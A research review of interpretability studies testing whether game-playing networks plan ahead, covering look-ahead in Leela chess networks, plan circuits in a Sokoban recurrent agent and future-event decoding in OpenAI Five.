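A network that finds a three-move combination in a single pass may have worked out the moves, or it may have recognised a kind of position in which the first move usually wins. Researchers examine and alter the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes before producing its answer, to determine which.

Most of this work uses a Leela policy network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to examine this network for look-ahead. Like Chessformer, the network has one token per square, and it scores each move from the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares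 involved in those moves.

Here, each player's turn counts as one move, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next turn.

### Choosing positions that need calculation

Many positions need no calculation, so the team looked for ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if the weak network assigned each winning move a probability of at most 10% and the strong network assigned each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, which meant the weak network assigned it a probability of at least 50%. Of the original puzzles, 22,500, or 2.5%, passed.

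In one position, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice to move the knight to g6.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* tests whether the information on a particular square matters to the network's choice:

1. The researchers make a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They pick a change that ruins the winning move according to the strong network but barely affects the weak network's choice. In the example, the change is on h6.
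2. They run the strong network on both positions and record its activations.
3. They run it on the original position again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
4. They measure how far the winning move's *log odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall, where p is the move's probability.

A large fall means the square held information the network needed. In the example, h6 matters most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the last.

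The same sequence appears across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The team compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the altered one and the landing squares of the first and third moves. That effect averaged 0.55, which would cut 50% to about 37%.

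The square of the opponent's reply was not as important, which is odd if the network works through the line move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because they chose puzzles in which the reply is obvious.

### Attention heads that link later moves to the first

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, information has to pass between the squares of those two moves. Attention heads carry this information, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares.

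When the team patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example).

Setting this weight to zero lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would cut a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

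The team also tested whether the network computes the effects of the third move. Many heads link squares that one type of piece can move between, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. The test stops the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its landing square. In the example, that would mean cutting the rook heads' links from h4 to every square except d4, where the rook starts, so that the network could still represent the move but not its effects.

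This experiment used puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move. Blocking the matching heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

### Probes for the third move

Patching can show that a square matters, but not what information it holds. For that, Jenner and colleagues used a *probe*, a small model trained to read one fact from the network's activations. Given the first move's landing square t, their probe scores every square y by

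score(y) = (U·h_y) · (V·h_t)

where h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares, and U and V are tables of numbers learned from 70% of the puzzles. The square with the highest score is the predicted landing square of the third move. In the example, t is g6 and the right answer is h4. A second probe of the same form then predicts where the piece comes from, here d4.

On the remaining puzzles, the probe found the right landing square 92% of the time after layer 12. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so the probe wasn't simply solving the puzzles itself. High accuracy was possible only because the puzzles have one clear line and the network had solved them all. A probe also can't show that the network uses the information the probe reads, but the patching and attention experiments provide evidence that it does.

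### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests on the same network to the fifth move and the seventh, which is the player's own fourth. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh their accuracy was low but still better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the network's limit.

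The results depended heavily on where the moves in a puzzle land. In the knight sacrifice, the first two moves land on the same square and the third on another, a pattern that Cruz writes as 112. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most for this pattern. When all three moves land on the same square (111), two heads in layer 11 mattered more. When all three land on different squares (123), no single head had a strong effect.

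In longer lines, the fifth move's square had a strong effect in puzzles of type 11223, where the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves elsewhere. It had almost no effect in type 11233. Cruz found signs that the same rule applies at the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. But the main head mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other lines.

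To test whether the network processes more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. The network therefore seems to process information about both lines.

This is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines. Because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, lowering one move's score raises the others' probabilities. The network could therefore produce the same result by scoring each line separately, with no information passing between them until the last step.

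*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines look-ahead in BT4, a newer Leela network. Lin, Jin and colleagues replaced the network's layers with approximations made of simpler *features*, such as "an enemy rook covers this square". For a given move, they found the features whose removal most changed the move's probability, then measured how these features affected one another. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

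The pathways of the two most likely moves were mostly separate. With 100 features for each move, the average overlap was 7.05% of the features in either set, or about 13 shared features. In positions where the network clearly favored one move, the overlap was 1.63%, or about three features. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features on the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but those on the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

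The network appears to evaluate rival moves in parallel, with little interaction. This separation may come partly from the network's design, since it calculates each move's final score from only two squares. The overlap rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. The approximations also lose up to about 40% of the variation in some layers' outputs.

The mate in one that BT4 missed shows what these pathways contain. White's queen can mate on h7 because a bishop on d3 protects it there. Cutting the links through which three features carried the bishop's influence to h7 lowered the mating move's probability from 28.8% to 23.4%. Adding a false signal that Black's rook defended h7 lowered it to 9.3%. Removing a feature that detects White's pawn on g2 raised it to 90.6%, almost the same effect as taking the pawn off the board. The researchers think the pawn led the network to give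 too much weight to defence. Most of these features describe which pieces currently attack or defend a square, so this example reveals more about tactical understanding than about long calculation.

### Reading out a move at every layer

Another method, the *logit lens*, tracks how a network's choice of move develops across its layers. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied it to the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passed the activations at that layer to the part of the network that scores moves, to see what the network would play if it stopped there.

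They ran a tournament among the resulting 16 players, which ranged from one that used only the processed input to one that used the full network. They also followed individual puzzles. In one, Black sacrifices a knight on g3, a pawn captures it, and a rook mates on h6. This is almost the same combination as White's knight sacrifice on g6, with the colours reversed.

| Last layer used | Elo | Top move in the puzzle | Probability of the winning knight move |
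|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 351 | Queen to f2 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 993 | Rook takes on e5 | 15.2% |
| 10 | 1082 | Queen check on g1 | 47.2% for the check, 25.4% for the knight |
| 11 | 1117 | Knight to g3 | 39.1% |
| 12 | 1356 | Rook to h6 | 28.0% |
| 13 | 1670 | Knight to g3 | 49.2% |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 | Knight to g3 | 87.6% |

Playing strength hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, then rises by more than 1,100 rating points over the last three layers. Information about the third move reaches the first move's square in those same three layers. This timing is consistent with look-ahead contributing to the network's strength, but many other computations also finish in those layers. The middle layers' low ratings may also understate what the network has computed by then, because it was never trained to choose a move from those layers.

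### Correct solutions that the network overrides

The layer-by-layer readings showed that the network sometimes ranks the right move first in a middle layer but then plays a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions *forgotten puzzles*. They collected 8,648 of them using criteria close to those of Jenner and colleagues, along with 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. In 68.3% of them, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one, neither a check nor a capture.

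The forgotten puzzles still showed signs of look-ahead. The third move's square had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and a probe identified that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The team then took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the final layer. When they cut the single attention weight from the third move's square to the first move's, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights instead. Cutting both the single weight and the corresponding weight in a head one layer later raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. The information may also travel by other routes, so these figures are minimum estimates of how often the middle layers' solution depends on look-ahead.

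The training targets did not cause the override. The team ran Leela's self-play search on each forgotten puzzle to see what target it would have given the network. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the winning move. In 97.0% of cases, the network also rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move it chose, so looking one move ahead would usually have favored the winning move over the chosen one.

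A small search finds most of the forgotten solutions. The team tested the normal engine and a version that took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer:

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal network | Forgotten puzzles solved, second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

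Here a puzzle counts as solved if the engine plays the right first move. The final layer makes these solutions harder to find, but without it, the network gets only 76.7% of the normally solved puzzles right in a single evaluation, and its rating falls by about 600 points.

### Steering the network towards riskier play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves, which are usually right in ordinary games but wrong in many puzzles. To measure this, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of an older version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. For each term c, they calculated how much the moves favoured by a layer would change it on average:

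Δc = Σ π(m) · (c(s′) − c(s))

Here π(m) is the layer's probability for move m, s is the current position, and s′ is the position after the move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

The team then tested the explanation by *steering*. They calculated which direction in the activations would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and pushed the layer 13 activations that way. They chose the strength of the push using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. With the push applied, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set.

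On the general set, steering raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before, but failed 129 that it had solved. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

Steering may have done more than recover solutions the network had already found. It also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, which the published percentages put at about 240 of the 519 new solutions. Steering may work partly by making the network more likely to play sacrifices and checks, which win unusually often in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested this and found that three of the four safety terms worked better than their link to such moves would predict. They count reluctance to sacrifice as part of the safety preference anyway.

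The improvement on puzzles does not guarantee better play in whole games, since the Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles became a weaker player. A network that tends to choose safe moves could also fail some puzzles but still win more games.

The team also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but tested the cause in only one. In that network, a failed puzzle is poor evidence that look-ahead failed, because the network may have found the solution and then overridden it.

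### The dispute over internal search

In a post with the same title as the paper *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner uses "look-ahead" to mean considering future moves to decide on the current one. By that definition, the evidence is strong for the selected puzzles. The network contains and uses information about a later move, and specific attention heads carry that information to where the current move is chosen.

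A reply on LessWrong, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, calls "look-ahead" a fuzzy term and disputes that the experiments reveal an algorithm or a form of reasoning. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Jenner and colleagues tested only single lines of play, not whether the network compares several, so they don't claim to have found search.

Pattern recognition might also produce the same results. Suppose the network learned a template for the knight sacrifice in which a knight can reach g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook can then reach the h-file. If h4 were part of that template, patching the square would break the match and lower the knight move's probability, and a probe could learn that the template goes with h4. The network would not have to compute what follows each move. Such a template is plausible because the same combination turned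 up in two studies with colours reversed, especially since Leela's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move.

Several results fit the template explanation well. The effects differ between types of position, are weaker when the opponent doesn't capture on the first move's square, and partly depend on whether the line ends in mate. Cruz also found signs that information can pass directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. A conventional search would carry a result back one move at a time and allow for the opponent's choice at each step.

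Other results are harder to explain with a separate template for every combination. The heads for a particular piece carry information about what that piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet. The main look-ahead head also seems to respond to the same arrangement of moves at different points in a line. A set of general rules for combining piece movements would explain both results, and would itself perform part of the look-ahead. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. As one test, Cruz proposes looking for the same mechanisms in positions absent from the training data, or in chess with slightly different rules.

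Even if the network does calculate, it must answer after 15 layers, while MCTS can keep adding positions and return to a line that looked bad at first. The published evidence for look-ahead extends to the seventh move at most and doesn't show the network generating new alternatives when its first candidates fail. It therefore doesn't show that the network is a mesa-optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, which would have to search through options for those that score well on an internal objective.

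Nobody knows how often look-ahead affects ordinary moves. The experiments used difficult tactical puzzles with clear solutions, and most included only puzzles that the strong network solved. In a quiet position with ten reasonable moves, there may be no single line to detect.

### Leela's training and the ChessBench networks

The Leela network studied by Jenner and colleagues learned to predict the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network. Representing the moves that such a search would examine should help with that task, so the training favors look-ahead. The experiments therefore can't show whether a chess network would learn to look ahead without a search to imitate. Agents that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without imitating a search are a better test of whether planning can arise that way.

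None of these studies examined the ChessBench networks in the same way. Jenner and colleagues say only that their findings raise the possibility that these networks also look ahead internally, since they are similar in design and strength to the one they studied. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the ChessBench networks might also override correct solutions, but did not test them.

As Monroe and colleagues point out, the ChessBench networks also have a token for each square, so researchers could patch them square by square. But the methods would need some changes, because the strongest version evaluates one given move at a time instead of scoring every move from its starting and landing squares. This gives less reason to expect it to store later moves on their landing squares. Its input already includes the first move, so researchers could start by testing whether it represents the opponent's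 best reply.

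## Looking inside recurrent agents for plans

Unlike Leela's chess network, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five have memory, so they could in principle work on a plan over many steps. The best evidence that a network can learn to do this comes from a much smaller agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Some mistakes show only many moves later, when the last box has no path to a target. In the version that researchers use, each level has four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. A greedy agent would take the nearest point even if that box then blocked the others.

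*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced an agent called DRC, short for deep repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM stores its memory as a grid that matches the board, whereas an ordinary LSTM stores it as a single list of numbers. In DRC, each layer has 32 numbers for every square. When the memory updates, the numbers for a square depend on the board and on the memory of the squares around it. The main version runs through its three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a *tick*. The memory then carries over to the next move.

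The agent learned only from its rewards, without a model of the game, a search procedure or solutions to copy. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. A large network without memory solved 96%, an agent that simulated the game with a learned model solved 84%, and an LSTM without the grid layout solved 74%.

Explicit search still did better on the hardest levels. A DRC with nine layers solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours. The two systems used different networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding search.

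### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues tested whether the DRC agent benefits from more time, as a search program does, by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while its network kept processing the same board. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. The LSTM without the grid layout did not improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and measured a gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps. They also looked at the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time. Without it, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

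The agent sometimes gains time on its own by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early ones. When the team retrained the agent with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, this replaced many of the circles.

These results suggest that the agent uses the extra steps to compute something useful, but they don't show that it computes a plan. The steps might just let the memory settle from its blank starting state.

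### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan inside a DRC agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

To find out whether the agent forms plans, they trained probes to answer two questions about every square: from which direction the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The probe's score for answer k is

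l_k = w_k · g

where g is the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, and w_k is a list of 32 weights learned from recorded games. The probe sees only one square and has only 160 weights, so it can't work out a route by itself. It still did far better than probes that read the board directly. On harder levels, a similar probe trained by Taufeeque and colleagues predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance.

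When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's answers as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes that linked boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once from tick to tick, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. The team compares this to a parallel *bidirectional search*, which works from both the start and the goal until the two parts meet. Searching from both ends can greatly reduce the number of sequences to examine. With three choices per step and a solution ten steps long, a search from one end may have to examine 3^10, or about 59,000, sequences, while two searches of five steps each cover only 2 × 3^5 = 486.

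The agent also revised routes that would not work. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target, but the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind it for the next push. Over the following ticks, the agent replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. This is the weakest evidence for planning, because it consists mostly of examples from levels the team designed to make plans easy to see. A broader test used 1,000 levels in which the agent had to stand still for five steps (15 ticks). During that time, the arrows became a better match for what the agent later did.

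To test whether the plan affects behaviour, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers changed its memory by adding the probe's own weights:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers added the weights for "never" on squares along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by taking the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

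| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes to the memory sometimes worked, so disturbing it may account for part of the effect. But changes made with the probe's weights worked much more often, especially in the last layer. The researchers also marked only the start of the long route, leaving the network to compute the rest. These results are good evidence that the arrows are part of a plan that guides the agent over many moves.

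The same kind of intervention was less reliable on ordinary hard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues could steer a box's route in a given direction 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if success in any of the three other directions counted. For the agent's own route, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. A likely reason is that the agent's route matters only when it isn't pushing a box. In the levels that Bush and colleagues built to test that route, the agent had to walk a long way to reach the boxes.

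### The circuit behind the plan

Probes can locate a plan without explaining how the network produces it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of that process to specific weights. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square. The team inspected all 96 and classified 59 as *path channels*. A path channel for pushing boxes right, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will move right, so researchers can read the plan without a probe.

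The network builds a route in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. **Starting.** Some weights respond to boxes and targets by activating path channels next to them.
2. **Extending.** Other weights spread this activity one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a route also carry these values back along it, which erases the last stretch and lets an alternative grow.
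4. **Choosing.** Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

Separate channels hold moves that are more than about ten steps away. The network needs them when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions at different times.

Several experiments support this account. When the team stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, because the same test on 37 path channels chosen at random cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box and agent movement changed the agent's action in 88.1% of cases.

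To test the pruning stage, the researchers found places where a route was about to fade next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This kept the route from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also have other functions, such as resolving the competition between directions.

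The account also led to a partial fix for one of the agent's failures. The agent had trained on 10×10 boards and failed on long zigzag levels larger than 15×15, because activity faded as a route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25×25, though it still failed on much larger ones.

The team found the same main components in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. Some behaviour remains unexplained, including how the agent decides to switch between boxes and why a small change to a wall sometimes changes its route. The findings may depend on the DRC design, because a memory shaped like the board makes it easy to store and extend routes.

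AI research agents have partly reproduced the earlier findings. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, but withheld the results of Bush and colleagues. On average, the research agents recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings. They were better at finding probes than at designing interventions, and they did not discover that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends. Chung is an author of both papers, so this is not a fully independent check.

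### Whether the Sokoban agent searches

Taufeeque and colleagues call the DRC agent a mesa-optimizer. A year earlier, several of the same researchers had concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search. They had found no stored value for each plan and no sign that the network represented several plans at once.

The circuit is evidence against part of that objection. In a level with two equally good routes, both are active at first and then one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for the suppression, both routes stayed active. They argue that the strength of activity along a route works somewhat like a value, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it.

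This value differs from the training reward, which penalises every step and so favours short routes. In one test, the researchers loaded a route of 7 squares and another of 13 into the network's memory, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. It usually picks short routes because they connect first, without measuring their length. Hubinger and colleagues warned about this kind of mismatch, although here it is harmless.

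Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one defines the term. It generates alternatives, drops some that fail and chooses among the rest, which is more than researchers have shown in Leela's network. But it makes these choices square by square, and nobody has found a part of the network that scores complete plans against an objective. It is reasonable to call this a simple learned search, but there is less support for the claim that the agent has its own objective.

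Both teams also found signs of plans in a Sokoban network without memory between moves, so such memory isn't essential for forming a plan. But it may let a network spread its planning over several moves. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), the best Sokoban agent with memory had four layers, while the best one without memory had eight and scored lower, with roughly the same computation.

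*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transformer that repeats one block of layers until its action probabilities stop changing. On Sokoban levels, it had about twice the success rate of an ordinary transformer with 16 times as many parameters. In the levels it solved, it used more repetitions when more pushes remained. Probes predicted the best future pushes more accurately after each repetition, but this alone doesn't show that the network used that information.

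### What OpenAI Five's memory predicts

OpenAI Five played a far more complicated game than Sokoban and also learned without search. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) tested whether the agent's LSTM memory contains information about its future actions. They trained small networks, called decoders, to predict events such as reaching a place on the map, destroying a tower, killing an opponent or dying.

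Many of these events lie beyond the 34-second pieces of games used in training. The team therefore gave each moment a label that depends on the next one:

y_t = max(γ·y_(t+1), x_t)

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. At the end of a piece, the decoder's own prediction replaces the unknown future. If each step is one of OpenAI Five's decisions, an event 30 seconds away has a label of about 0.78, and one 90 seconds away about 0.47.

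The decoders could predict the team's objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and they could predict further ahead as OpenAI Five trained longer. In the first game against the world champions, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, then stopped predicting it when an enemy hero came to defend the tower. The memory held information about events this far ahead even though training adjusted it over stretches of only 2.1 seconds.

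Raiman and colleagues interpret this as evidence of planning, but a decoder could predict what a team will do without detecting a plan. A team that has just won a fight beside an undefended tower will usually attack the tower, so a decoder could learn to predict the attack even if the memory recorded only the fight and the tower. The decoders also predicted when the enemy team would destroy buildings, and they can't have done that by reading OpenAI Five's intentions. The researchers don't report a comparison with decoders given only the current state of the game, which would help show whether the memory stores a plan or just a good description of the situation.

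### Decoding a plan and showing that it matters

As with the chess probes, decoding a plan doesn't show that the agent uses it. To show that it does, researchers have to change the plan and see the agent's behaviour change to match. The behaviour has to match the new plan specifically, because almost any large disturbance will make an agent act differently.

| Study | Agent | Predicts future actions or events | Changing the information redirects the agent |
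|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | DRC in Sokoban | Yes | Yes, in specially built levels |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | DRC in Sokoban | Yes | Yes for boxes, weakly for the agent's own route |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | DRC in Sokoban | Yes | Yes, and the circuit is partly known |
| Raiman and colleagues | OpenAI Five | Yes | Not tested |

The Sokoban studies meet the causal standard, but the OpenAI Five study does not. Researchers could run a similar experiment on OpenAI Five by adjusting its memory until the decoder predicted an attack on a different tower, then checking whether the heroes went there. If they did, and random changes of the same size had no such effect, the evidence for a plan would be much stronger.

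There appears to be no comparable published study of AlphaStar or GT Sophy. AlphaStar would be a natural subject, because its large LSTM could store a plan throughout a match. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) shows that probes can decode information from the memory of a recurrent agent that plays capture the flag. The probes decoded facts about the current situation, such as whether an opponent held the agent's flag, which is less demanding than decoding a plan.

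The version of GT Sophy that raced in 2021 had no recurrent memory, so it would have had to form any plan from scratch at each decision. The later agent in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* has a recurrent memory, which its developers added to retain the track layout and opponents' positions. This memory might also hold information about the agent's next moves.
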